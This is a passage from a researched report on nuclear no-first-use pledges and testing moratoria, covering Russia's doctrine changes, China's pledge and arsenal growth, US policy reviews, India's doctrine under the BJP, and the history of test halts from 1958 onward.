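| 2024 | An attack that poses a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

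Wars changed Russia's threshold for using nuclear weapons more than domestic politics did. In 1996 and 1997, as NATO prepared to expand eastward, some officials wanted tougher nuclear language. Sokov writes that a working group of several ministries rejected this and kept the 1993 wording, which the foreign ministry supported. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Russia's Security Council, whose secretary was Vladimir Putin, met that April and apparently told the military to find ways of deterring a similar campaign against Russia. Within weeks the armed forces tried out limited nuclear use in an exercise, and the 2000 doctrine lowered the threshold.

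The revision of November 19, 2024 also followed events on the battlefield. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that Putin signed it less than two days after reports that Washington would let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Besides lowering the threshold, the revision treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as an attack by both. It also allows Russia to respond once it detects a massive launch of aircraft, drones or cruise missiles across its border. PISM interprets the changes as an attempt to frighten NATO governments out of arming Ukraine, and as a sign that the war had weakened Russia's conventional forces.

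Russia has lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons but has not acted on the change. Ukraine had already seized part of the Kursk region and sent drones deep into Russia without triggering a nuclear response. Starchak (2024), in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?*, concludes that the country's red lines are visible only on the battlefield. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, gives the doctrine's text somewhat more weight. After Putin's threats in February 2022 drew almost universal condemnation, Russian officials retreated to the conditions in their published doctrine. Even a permissive document therefore limited what they could plausibly threaten, though the government then loosened it.

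The 2024 text was still in force in early December 2026, and Savenko (2026), a Russian journalist, treats it as the current doctrine. Russia's public statements since 2024 have been mixed. In October 2026 Putin said it was essential that weapons of mass destruction never be used, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026). In November, about a week after Putin joined the Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war, the former president Dmitry Medvedev wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, adds that Medvedev holds little direct power.

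### China's promise since 1964

China exploded its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, and announced the same day that it would never, "at any time and under any circumstances", use nuclear weapons first. Its leaders have repeated the pledge ever since, through Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping's reforms and the rise of Xi Jinping. No law requires them to keep it, nor does any treaty with the other nuclear powers as a group. The Communist Party leadership could drop the pledge without a vote in the legislature.

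The first crisis came in 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. That October the Chinese leadership left Beijing and put its missile force on alert, but it did not withdraw its no-first-use pledge. This is weak evidence of restraint, because China had only a handful of missiles and a first strike on the Soviet Union would have been suicidal.

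In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. A Chinese general, Xiong Guangkai, told a former American official that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. Many Americans took this as a nuclear threat. The official later said Xiong meant that Washington could no longer threaten China with nuclear weapons, as it had in the 1950s, because China could now hit back. That meaning is consistent with no first use. A senior arms control diplomat, Sha Zukang, reportedly went further in 1996, saying that the pledge did not cover Taiwan because Taiwan was part of China. The government never adopted that reading as policy.

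In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign journalists that if American missiles struck Chinese territory in a war over Taiwan, China would have to respond with nuclear weapons. He said this was his own view, and the foreign minister restated the no-first-use pledge. The army reportedly gave Zhu a formal reprimand. At the time, Chinese strategists were debating whether the pledge should still hold if an enemy attacked nuclear bases or large dams with conventional bombs. The leadership kept the unconditional wording, even though some nationalists would probably have welcomed an exception for Taiwan.

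In April 2013, China published a defence white paper that did not mention its no-first-use pledge. James Acton, an American nuclear analyst, asked in the *New York Times* whether the policy was changing. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese general, replied that the paper dealt with a different subject, and the defence ministry confirmed the pledge within days. Acton's worry was reasonable, since Russia had dropped its own pledge twenty years earlier by leaving it out of a document. The wording returned in the 2015 and 2019 white papers, and the 2019 paper's nuclear passages largely repeated the earlier text, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019).

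China restated the pledge most fully in November 2025, in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The document repeats the 1964 formula and adds that China has "the most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of any nuclear-weapon state. That claim is fair if judged only by the pledge's wording.

### Do China's forces still fit the promise?

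For decades China's arsenal made its no-first-use pledge easy to believe. China had perhaps two hundred warheads, stored most of them away from their missiles, and had no satellites that could warn of an attack. Such a force could hardly have disarmed the United States or Russia, and its crews would have needed time to prepare a launch. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) observes that Mao's successors appeared to follow his precedent of keeping a restrained force until Xi took office.

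Sceptics of China's pledge point first to its nuclear build-up. China now has about 600 operational warheads, and American intelligence expects it to have roughly 1,000 by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). Satellite images revealed three large fields of missile silos in 2021, and the Pentagon judged in its December 2025 annual report that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos. In July 2026 China fired a missile into the Pacific, only its third such test. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the test highlighted how little outsiders know about the reasons for the build-up.

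An enemy knows where the silos are, so missiles that wait out an attack in them may not survive it. A silo force is therefore most useful if it can launch while the enemy's warheads are still in flight. American officials believe China is building the radars, satellites and procedures to do this, a posture known as launch on warning or launch under attack. The 2025 white paper mentions improvements in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", which the Arms Control Association reads as close to the American claim but short of confirming it.

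Launching under attack does not break a no-first-use pledge if the attack is real, because the enemy has already fired. If the warning is false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it had kept its pledge. The old force, which could only retaliate slowly, ran much less risk of this. The change therefore makes an accidental breach more likely, but it is weak evidence of Chinese intentions.

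The Pentagon went further in its 2024 report, judging that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival. This is an estimate of how leaders would act in desperation, and it would be plausible for almost any nuclear state.

Analysts who still take China's pledge seriously rely on what its military writes and practises. Its manuals describe one kind of nuclear campaign, the counterattack, and missile crews train to sit out a nuclear strike in tunnels before they fire. Even the escalation steps in China's 2008 defence white paper fit this pattern, because a nuclear threat puts the missile force on alert and a nuclear attack leads to a counterattack. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* notes that the white paper also renewed the no-first-use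 pledge. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* counts no first use among the principles that have lasted 30 years despite major changes in China's capabilities.

These analysts attribute the build-up to improvements in American missile defences and conventional precision weapons, which together could leave a small Chinese force with too few missiles to retaliate. A country that expects to lose its arsenal in a first strike has reason to fire early, so a larger force could make the pledge easier to keep. The white paper blames American policy in similar terms but gives few details of what China is building or why. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* criticises it for avoiding the questions that dominate current arms control debates.

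Both sides are partly right because they are answering different questions. The manuals and white papers are good evidence that China's official policy is still retaliation only. But Mao could not have gained any advantage by using nuclear weapons first, whereas a Chinese leader in 2030 might, at least against bases or fleets in the western Pacific. China's restraint is coming to depend less on its hardware and more on its leaders' choices, which outsiders find much harder to judge. The white paper offers the pledge itself as evidence, calling it "the most practical measure of transparency".

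### Why Washington kept the option of first use

The United States considered a no-first-use pledge and a softer formula called "sole purpose" in reviews in 2010, 2016 and 2022, and turned down both each time. Under sole purpose, a government declares that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter or respond to a nuclear attack. This states why the country has the weapons but does not strictly rule out using them first, for example to pre-empt an attack.

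Some of the objections came from allies. The United States has promised to defend its NATO partners, Japan, South Korea and Australia, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Some of them fear an overwhelming conventional attack, or a chemical or biological one, and want the attacker to worry about a nuclear response. The 2010 review concluded that there was still a "narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter such attacks. In 2016 the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, reportedly told an American admiral that a no-first-use pledge would weaken deterrence of North Korea, though Abe denied it. Before the 2022 review, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia reportedly lobbied against a change. But allied governments did not always agree. Katsuya Okada, Japan's foreign minister during the 2010 review, had argued for no first use.

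The domestic objections came mostly from officials and legislators rather than voters. In 2010 a no-first-use pledge would have given Senate opponents of New START another argument against the treaty. In 2016 Obama's secretaries of state, defence and energy all reportedly advised against a pledge. Obama had only months left in office, so his successor could have cancelled it almost at once. Joe Biden had supported sole purpose as vice president and again as a candidate, but his administration concluded in its review that either sole purpose or no first use would create "an unacceptable level of risk", given the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were developing. Russia invaded Ukraine during the review. Republicans in Congress opposed any change, and a Democratic bill to make no first use the law had made no progress.

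The two sets of objections are hard to separate completely because American officials often cited the allies when they argued against a pledge at home. The allies' objections probably mattered more in 2016 and 2022. Both presidents were sympathetic to a pledge and could have announced one without Congress, but neither could have stopped Japan or Poland from doubting American protection.

An American pledge would also have had to persuade Russia and China, which words alone were unlikely to do. A pledge is easy to announce, and no inspector can verify what a president intends to do in a crisis. Russian and Chinese planners would have looked instead at the hundreds of American missiles ready to launch within minutes, much as American planners had looked at Soviet warheads in East Germany. Allies might therefore have believed the pledge enough to feel exposed, even if rivals did not believe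 it. China wants the five recognised nuclear powers to make the promise together, as the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes, but a joint promise would be just as hard to verify.

To be believed, the United States would probably have had to change its forces as well, for instance by taking missiles off high alert, which would have meant giving up military options it wanted to keep. It has since moved in the opposite direction. According to Perry World House, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage the risk that a conventional war turns nuclear.

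## India's no-first-use policy under nationalist governments

Unlike the Soviet Union and China, which also pledged no first use, India has governments that must win elections. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, adopted the pledge in 1998 and campaigned in 2014 on revising the doctrine that contains it. The BJP has governed since that election without changing the published text, although two of its defence ministers have publicly questioned the policy and India has twice exchanged air strikes with nuclear-armed Pakistan.

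### From the 1998 tests to the 2003 statement

The BJP's 1998 manifesto promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", according to Brookings. India tested nuclear devices in May 1998, within two months of the party taking office, and Pakistan followed later that month. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee coupled the tests with a promise of no first use, which presented the new arsenal as defensive. L.K. Advani, a senior minister, used the tests to demand that Pakistan "roll back its anti-India policy".

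A year later, Indian troops discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed into the Kargil area of Indian-held Kashmir. India fought a war to push them out, and neither side used nuclear weapons. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the American political scientists Clary and Narang describe how the war ended Indian hopes that nuclear weapons would keep the peace. Indian officials concluded that Pakistan had attacked because its nuclear arsenal limited how hard India could hit back.

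The government published a draft doctrine on August 17, 1999, about three weeks after the fighting stopped. An advisory board had written it, and Vajpayee's caretaker cabinet had not approved it. The draft states that India "will not be the first to initiate a nuclear strike" (Arms Control Association, *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*). Clary and Narang see a loophole in "initiate", because an Indian leader could argue that Pakistan had initiated a strike as soon as it began preparing one. But the draft also describes the policy as "retaliation only" and calls no first use India's "basic commitment", so the board probably didn't intend the loophole. Either way, a nationalist government that had just fought a war and was about to face voters saw no need to drop the promise.

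Vajpayee's language was looser than the draft's. In February 2000 he said that Pakistan was threatening a nuclear attack and was mistaken if it thought India "would wait for them to drop a bomb". The remark caused little debate in India.

The next crisis began in December 2001, when terrorists attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised its whole army for the first time since 1971 and kept it in the field for months, but did not attack. A year later, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, boasted that "we defeated our enemy without going to war" and said he had warned India not to expect a conventional war. Clary and Narang write that this boast convinced India to publish a nuclear doctrine. The government was under pressure to make the doctrine tougher. Dawn's *India developing Agni-III* (2003) mentions reports that its nuclear advisers wanted to scrap no first use.

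The cabinet's security committee kept the no-first-use pledge and threatened harsher retaliation. Its statement of January 4, 2003 allows India to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere (Prime Minister's Office, 2003). The retaliation would be "massive". Because "anywhere" includes Pakistani soil, the threat also covers a small nuclear strike on Indian troops who have invaded Pakistan.

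The statement has one explicit exception. After "a major attack" with biological or chemical weapons on India or its forces, India "will retain the option of retaliating with nuclear weapons". India could therefore use nuclear weapons first in a war and still follow its doctrine. Clary and Narang suggest that the policy is really no first use of weapons of mass destruction. Only the Indian government would decide whether an attack was major enough.

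The ministers who approved this statement could have replaced it at their next meeting without asking parliament. When a member of the upper house asked whether Musharraf's threats had led to a review, a junior minister pointed to the January statement, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Review of nuclear defence policy* (2003). The government has published only this summary of the doctrine, so outsiders cannot check whether the full version has further exceptions.

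### A campaign promise and two defence ministers

The first official departure from the 2003 wording came under a government led by the BJP's main rival, the Congress party. In a 2010 speech, the national security adviser, Shivshankar Menon, described the policy as "no first use against non-nuclear weapons states", which would exclude Pakistan and China from the pledge. Some analysts thought he had misspoken, and others thought he was sending a signal. The uncorrected speech was still on the foreign ministry's website when Clary and Narang wrote about it.

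In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a very short-range missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead against invading Indian troops. Two people involved in drafting the BJP's 2014 manifesto said they wanted to reconsider no first use because of Pakistan's progress with such battlefield weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Modi vows to keep 'no first use' nuclear policy*. The manifesto promised to "study in detail India's nuclear doctrine, and revise and update it" but did not mention no first use. Party spokesmen, however, said that a review of no first use would be a priority, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2014).

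This version of the promise lasted about a week. Narendra Modi, the party's candidate for prime minister, told a television interviewer that no first use had been a great initiative of Vajpayee's and that "there is no compromise on that". He also called it "a reflection of our cultural inheritance". The Express Tribune (2014) reported that the party's president, Rajnath Singh, said "We don't intend to reverse it". The Indian analyst Gurmeet Kanwal, in CSIS's *India's Nuclear Doctrine*, thinks Modi said this because he expected criticism from abroad. The reassurance evidently didn't hurt him at home, since the BJP won the election easily.

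In November 2016 Manohar Parrikar, Modi's defence minister, brought up the pledge while answering an unrelated question at a book event. "A lot of people say India has a no-first-use nuclear policy," he said, and asked, "why should I bind myself?" He said he would rather call India a responsible nuclear power that would not use its weapons irresponsibly. Parrikar said this was his personal view. He also called the written doctrine a "guideline", and the government never formally rebuked him.

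The Balakot crisis began in February 2019, when a suicide bomber killed about 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India, weeks from a general election, bombed a suspected militant camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistan launched its own air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured its pilot, as H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 127* (2019) recounts. Neither government changed its nuclear policy, but Modi said while campaigning that India had not kept its nuclear bombs "for Diwali", a Hindu festival celebrated with fireworks, according to The Asian Age. He was mocking Pakistan's nuclear threats by reminding the crowd that India could make them too, but he did not say which side would fire first.

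Singh, who had ruled out a reversal in 2014, was defence minister by August 2019. On the first anniversary of Vajpayee's death, he visited the site of the 1998 tests and praised Vajpayee for making India a nuclear power that was "firmly committed" to no first use. He wrote on Twitter that India had "strictly adhered" to the doctrine, then added, "What happens in future depends on the circumstances" (The Hindu (2019)). Dalton (2019) quotes a spoken version that began "Till today, our nuclear policy is 'no first use'".

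Singh's sentence is literally true of any promise a government can withdraw, and Brezhnev attached a similar condition to his own pledge in 1982. But Singh volunteered it at a nuclear test site, less than two weeks after the government had angered Pakistan by revoking Kashmir's autonomy. He also put it in writing, so it is harder to dismiss as a slip than Parrikar's remark. In *Why India wants to break its decades-old nuclear pledge*, written for BBC News, Clary and Narang (2019) interpreted Singh's statement as a signal that the commitment was neither absolute nor permanent.

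### The four-day war of May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and began striking Pakistani territory on May 7 in Operation Sindoor. The two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons and then denied that one was planned. After the ceasefire, Modi declared that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

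The war did not change India's pledge, but it made defiance of Pakistan's nuclear threats a standard part of Indian rhetoric. The Indian newspaper report *India deployed nuclear warheads, claims SIPRI* (The Pioneer, 2026) concludes that India had in a way called Pakistan's nuclear bluff. The Pakistani editorial *No to strategic imbalance* (The Express Tribune, 2026) says the four-day war brought both countries to the brink of a nuclear exchange. Each newspaper is close to its own government's view, and the outcome fits either account.

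India can ignore a nuclear threat without breaching no first use, and if it can punish Pakistan with conventional missiles, it has less reason to use nuclear weapons first. But each deeper strike into Pakistan endangers the pledge indirectly, by bringing Pakistani commanders closer to the point at which they have threatened to use nuclear weapons. An Indian prime minister who believed they were about to do so would have to decide whether to wait or strike first.

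### Is India preparing to strike first?

Clary and Narang argue that India has been acquiring the means to strike first. They start from a weakness in the 2003 doctrine. If Pakistan destroyed an Indian tank column with one small nuclear weapon, the doctrine would commit India to massive retaliation, which most observers took to mean destroying Pakistani cities. Few people believe an Indian leader would kill millions of civilians in response. A smaller retaliation would be more believable, but Pakistan would still have its long-range missiles and could use them to destroy Indian cities.

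The third option is a *counterforce* strike, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Pakistan has perhaps several dozen long-range launchers on land. India could try to destroy most of them and shoot down whatever Pakistan fired from the rest. But if Pakistan expected such a strike, it would have a strong reason to launch its whole arsenal first. India would then have to attack before Pakistan did, possibly before any nuclear weapon had exploded. Clary and Narang suggest that this is why several senior Indians have looked for a way to reconcile pre-emption with the pledge.

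Their main source is Menon, who managed nuclear strategy as national security adviser. In his 2016 memoir he described a "potential gray area" in which India might find it useful to strike first, for instance if it were certain that an enemy was about to launch. He wrote that the public doctrine did not address this scenario. B.S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, went further and argued for replacing no first use with deliberate ambiguity.

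India's growing military capabilities are further evidence. Between 2003 and 2018 its stockpile grew from 30–40 warheads to 130–140, and the resolution of its best imaging satellite improved from 5.8 metres to 0.65 metres. India also acquired more accurate missiles, some of them stored in sealed canisters for quick launch, and was working on missile defences and on missiles with several warheads each. A country that planned only to retaliate against cities would not need such precision or speed. Clary and Narang accept that India built its longer-range missiles mostly with China in mind, but they do not accept that China explains the other developments.

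A sceptical article from the Stimson Center quotes K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, who called fears of disarming first strikes between small nuclear powers "think-tank myths". Other critics argued that India had too few weapons, and too little surveillance, to find and destroy every Pakistani missile. Narang himself had said that India could not yet do this, and an article in War on the Rocks replies that the aspiration alone is worrying. One contribution to a debate on the website South Asian Voices argued that India's policy had not shifted at all.

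India's better satellites and missiles are ambiguous evidence about its commitment to no first use. Sealed, mobile missiles are quick to fire, but a country that intends to retaliate also needs them because they are easier to hide from an attack. Clary and Narang thought an extended-range version of the BrahMos, an accurate cruise missile, looked well suited to attacking nuclear forces. In May 2025 India reportedly fired BrahMos missiles with conventional warheads at Pakistani air bases.

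The quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the speakers had retired or were giving personal opinions, and Menon concluded in the same book that declaring no first use served India's interests. Clary and Narang answer that the government had many chances to deny that its thinking had changed and never did. But a government that wanted to keep Pakistan guessing would stay silent whether or not it planned to strike first. The silence shows that Indian leaders are comfortable leaving the policy in doubt, though it is much weaker evidence of whether they would order a first strike.

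### Why the government has not repealed the pledge

India gives up little by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. Its conventional forces are stronger than Pakistan's, so Pakistan is the side that depends on threatening first use. India is weaker than China, but it could not destroy China's arsenal by striking first and would suffer devastating retaliation.

No first use has also improved India's standing abroad. India never signed the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and for decades this shut it out of most trade in reactors and uranium. In September 2008 its foreign minister reaffirmed no first use and India's halt to nuclear testing. A day later, the main nuclear exporters agreed to exempt India from their ban. If India repealed the policy, those governments would have a reason to regret the exemption.

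A third reason is civilian control. Under the 2003 statement, only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise a nuclear strike. For years India reportedly kept warheads apart from missiles, partly so that no officer could launch a nuclear weapon without political approval. Forces ready to strike first need assembled weapons in military hands, and Indian politicians were long reluctant to allow that.

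This last restraint may be weakening. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12 of India's roughly 190 warheads as deployed in January 2026. Every earlier yearbook had listed the whole arsenal as stored. The Wire (2026) stresses that SIPRI says only that India "may now occasionally deploy" a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. India's World adds that this is an outside estimate, which the defence ministry has not confirmed. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* also reports that India has fielded the Agni-V, a missile able to carry several warheads. Warheads on a submarine are hard for an enemy to destroy, which makes it easier to wait and retaliate, but the crew has to carry them ready for use.

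For a nationalist government, hinting at a change has advantages over making one. Repeal would be a specific act that foreign governments could condemn and Pakistan could cite to justify more weapons. It would also discard part of the legacy of Vajpayee, whom the BJP reveres. A minister who publicly asks why India should bind itself appeals to voters who like toughness, while Indian diplomats can still point to the unchanged text. If the reaction is bad, the government can dismiss the remark as a personal opinion. Clary and Narang make a similar point about military planning: reinterpreting the doctrine to permit pre-emption would probably do India less harm than publicly abandoning it.

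Because of the hints, Pakistan has to plan for the possibility that India won't keep its pledge. In October 2026 two advisers to Pakistan's nuclear command said India was moving towards a "prepared, potentially first-use capable nuclear posture", and that Pakistan would reconsider its own deployments. The Express Tribune's editorial cited the reported submarine warheads as a reason to doubt India's promise. Pakistan rejects no first use for itself and has an interest in portraying India as the aggressor, so the advisers may have exaggerated its fears. But if Pakistan responds by dispersing its weapons or preparing to fire them sooner, Indian leaders will have more reason to consider striking first.

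### The position in late 2026

India's official policy is still no first use. On October 9, 2026, an Indian diplomat told a United Nations committee that India would not bow to Pakistan's nuclear blackmail. Ten days later Manish Tewari, an opposition Congress party member of parliament speaking for India, told the same committee that the country maintained "a posture of No First Use" and that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) reported that India was ready to turn its nuclear promises into "multilateral legal arrangements".

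India has proposed a no-first-use treaty since its 1999 draft nuclear doctrine, and the offer carries little risk while China is the only other nuclear power with a similar policy. A treaty would make it harder for a future Indian cabinet to drop the promise at a single meeting. Its drafters would also have to settle whether firing at an enemy who is about to launch counts as first use, which India has left open in public.

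## Nuclear and anti-satellite test moratoria

India also declared a moratorium, or voluntary halt, on nuclear testing after its 1998 tests, and it has kept that promise. A state can end a moratorium without breaking a treaty. Outsiders can judge whether a state is complying more easily than with a no-first-use pledge, because seismometers can detect a test without anyone having to wait for a war.

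Major nuclear powers have halted their tests three times. The first halt lasted from November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In the second, the Soviet Union stopped alone in August 1985 and resumed testing about 19 months later. The third began in the early 1990s and had not openly collapsed by October 2026, although Trump had told his government a year earlier to test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

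### The first halt, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The pause would begin on October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. All three governments rushed to carry out extra tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union conducted two more in the first days of November before stopping. Each leader could withdraw his promise simply by announcing it.

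The talks soon ran into trouble over verification. New data from Nevada suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than scientists had thought in 1958. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off inside a huge cavity. American negotiators wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept.

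On December 29, 1959, two days before the American pledge not to test expired, Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing". He promised only to announce any resumption in advance. Nikita Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. The United States was no longer bound by a pledge, but neither side tested in 1960.

American scientists also worked close to the limit of what the moratorium allowed. From January 1960, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran a few dozen "hydronuclear" experiments, in which the nuclear material released less energy than a pound of ordinary explosive. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests, although they would have counted as such under the stricter definition that governments adopted in the 1990s.

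France tested its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara on February 13, 1960, and three more by the end of April 1961. Charles de Gaulle had not promised to refrain from testing and did not want to stop before France had a working weapon. But France belonged to NATO, so Soviet officials could argue that the West was still testing through an ally.

On July 10, 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would damage the Geneva talks, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the group. The Berlin Wall went up in August. On August 30 the Soviet government announced the resumption, citing French tests and Western threats, and it conducted the first test two days later. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, at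 roughly 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing on September 15.

A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet crews were almost certainly getting ready while their government still professed restraint. Khrushchev could cite Eisenhower's statement against the charge of bad faith and use the French tests as an excuse, but the timing suggests he resumed testing to frighten the West over Berlin. His designers also had large new warheads to test. American voters were unlikely to oppose a US resumption, since a Gallup poll that July had found them in favour by about two to one. President John F. Kennedy said the following year that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

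### Gorbachev stops alone, 1985 to 1987

A 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground but did not reduce their number. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet testing on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and said the halt would continue into 1986 if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, that no one could verify a halt, and that the United States needed to test new warheads.

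The United States exploded more than 20 nuclear devices during the Soviet testing moratorium. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, though many of his generals disliked it. In December 1986 his government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test took place on February 3, and the Soviet Union followed with its own on February 26.

Gorbachev had some support in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union accepted monitoring. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, because they did not want to seem to undercut the president. Continuing to test did Reagan no obvious harm. The Soviet halt did help with verification. In July 1986 Gorbachev let private American seismologists set up instruments near the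 main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which earlier Soviet leaders would not have allowed.

### Congress takes over the American halt

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, after mass protests in Kazakhstan against its main test site. France paused testing in April 1992. In the United States, Congress acted first. The House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt on June 4, 1992, according to LCV, an environmental group that records legislators' votes. On August 3, the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a longer plan, proposed in an amendment by Republican Mark Hatfield and Democrats Jim Exon and George Mitchell.

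According to LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*, the plan began with nine months without tests. Over the next three and a quarter years, the government could carry out up to 15 tests to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. All underground testing would end after September 30, 1996. The Senate text made an exception if the Commonwealth of Independent States, the grouping of former Soviet republics, tested after that date. The final law ended the ban if any "foreign state" did so.

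President George H.W. Bush signed limits on nuclear testing into law on October 2, 1992, a month before an election. He objected to the limits, but they were part of a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) notes that a tower still stands in Nevada over the shaft for Icecap, a joint American-British test that was nearly ready when the law stopped it. Daryl Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for a test ban.

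In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022), Moniz credits the law with prompting other countries to stop testing. This overstates its influence, since Russia and France had already paused, though the law did end British testing because Britain tested in Nevada. The law had a bigger effect at home, where a president who wanted to continue testing after 1996 would have had to ask Congress to change it.

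Bill Clinton never used the 15 permitted tests and extended the halt even after China tested in October 1993. Some senators tried to keep the option of testing open. In 1995 a defence bill included a programme of hydronuclear experiments, which Exon tried to remove, according to the Congressional Record. The next year the White House opposed an amendment on testing by senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid, warning in a letter printed in the Congressional Record of "a genuine risk of delaying or derailing" the negotiations on a worldwide ban.

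In France, a change of president ended the halt. Jacques Chirac took office in May 1995 and announced within weeks that France would resume tests in the Pacific. People in several countries boycotted French wine, and there were riots in Tahiti. Chirac ended the series in January 1996, after six of the eight planned tests, and closed the test site. He had said France needed a last set of data to simulate explosions in future, and it has not tested since.

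The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, which its negotiators took to mean any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. Officials call this the zero-yield standard. The treaty has 188 signatures but will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them have never done so (the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

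### Why the halt survived the Senate vote

On October 13, 1999, the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority for approval. Opponents doubted that very small tests could be detected and that American warheads would stay reliable without explosive testing. The US moratorium on testing continued anyway, because it had never depended on the treaty.

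By then the moratorium did not depend on the 1992 law either. That law forbade American tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", and India and Pakistan had tested in May 1998. On a plain reading, those tests ended the legal ban. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence act for fiscal 2026 would end the moratorium through this clause, but Congress wrote the clause in 1992, and Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) shows it in the statute book long before Trump raised the subject. Since 1998 American restraint has been mainly a presidential policy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that each president since the treaty opened for signature has continued the moratorium. George W. Bush did so while opposing the treaty, and the first Trump administration restated the policy in 2018.

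Signing a treaty also creates a duty not to defeat its purpose before it enters into force. In September 2016 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France stated that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). No court would enforce this duty against a nuclear power, and it probably matters most to diplomats and government lawyers.

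Self-interest better explains why the United States has not resumed nuclear testing. It carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, more than all other countries combined, and has better computers for using the results. If everyone resumed, China would learn far more than the United States. Politics in Nevada, where the test site is located, is another obstacle. The state's politicians remember radioactive fallout from the early tests, and both parties compete for the state in presidential elections.

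### What replaced the explosions

The halt has also lasted because the United States paid for a substitute for testing. In 1993 Clinton set up the *stockpile stewardship* programme to keep warheads reliable without exploding them. Technicians take old warheads apart and check the components. Supercomputers simulate a detonation, and scientists check the simulations against records from past tests. Giant lasers compress pellets of fuel to recreate some of the conditions inside a weapon.

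Scientists also carry out *subcritical experiments* in tunnels in Nevada. They squeeze plutonium with chemical explosives and photograph it with X-rays, but design each experiment so that no self-sustaining chain reaction can begin. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 up to August 2025, and officials planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The zero-yield standard permits these experiments, but a distant seismometer can't confirm that one stayed subcritical.

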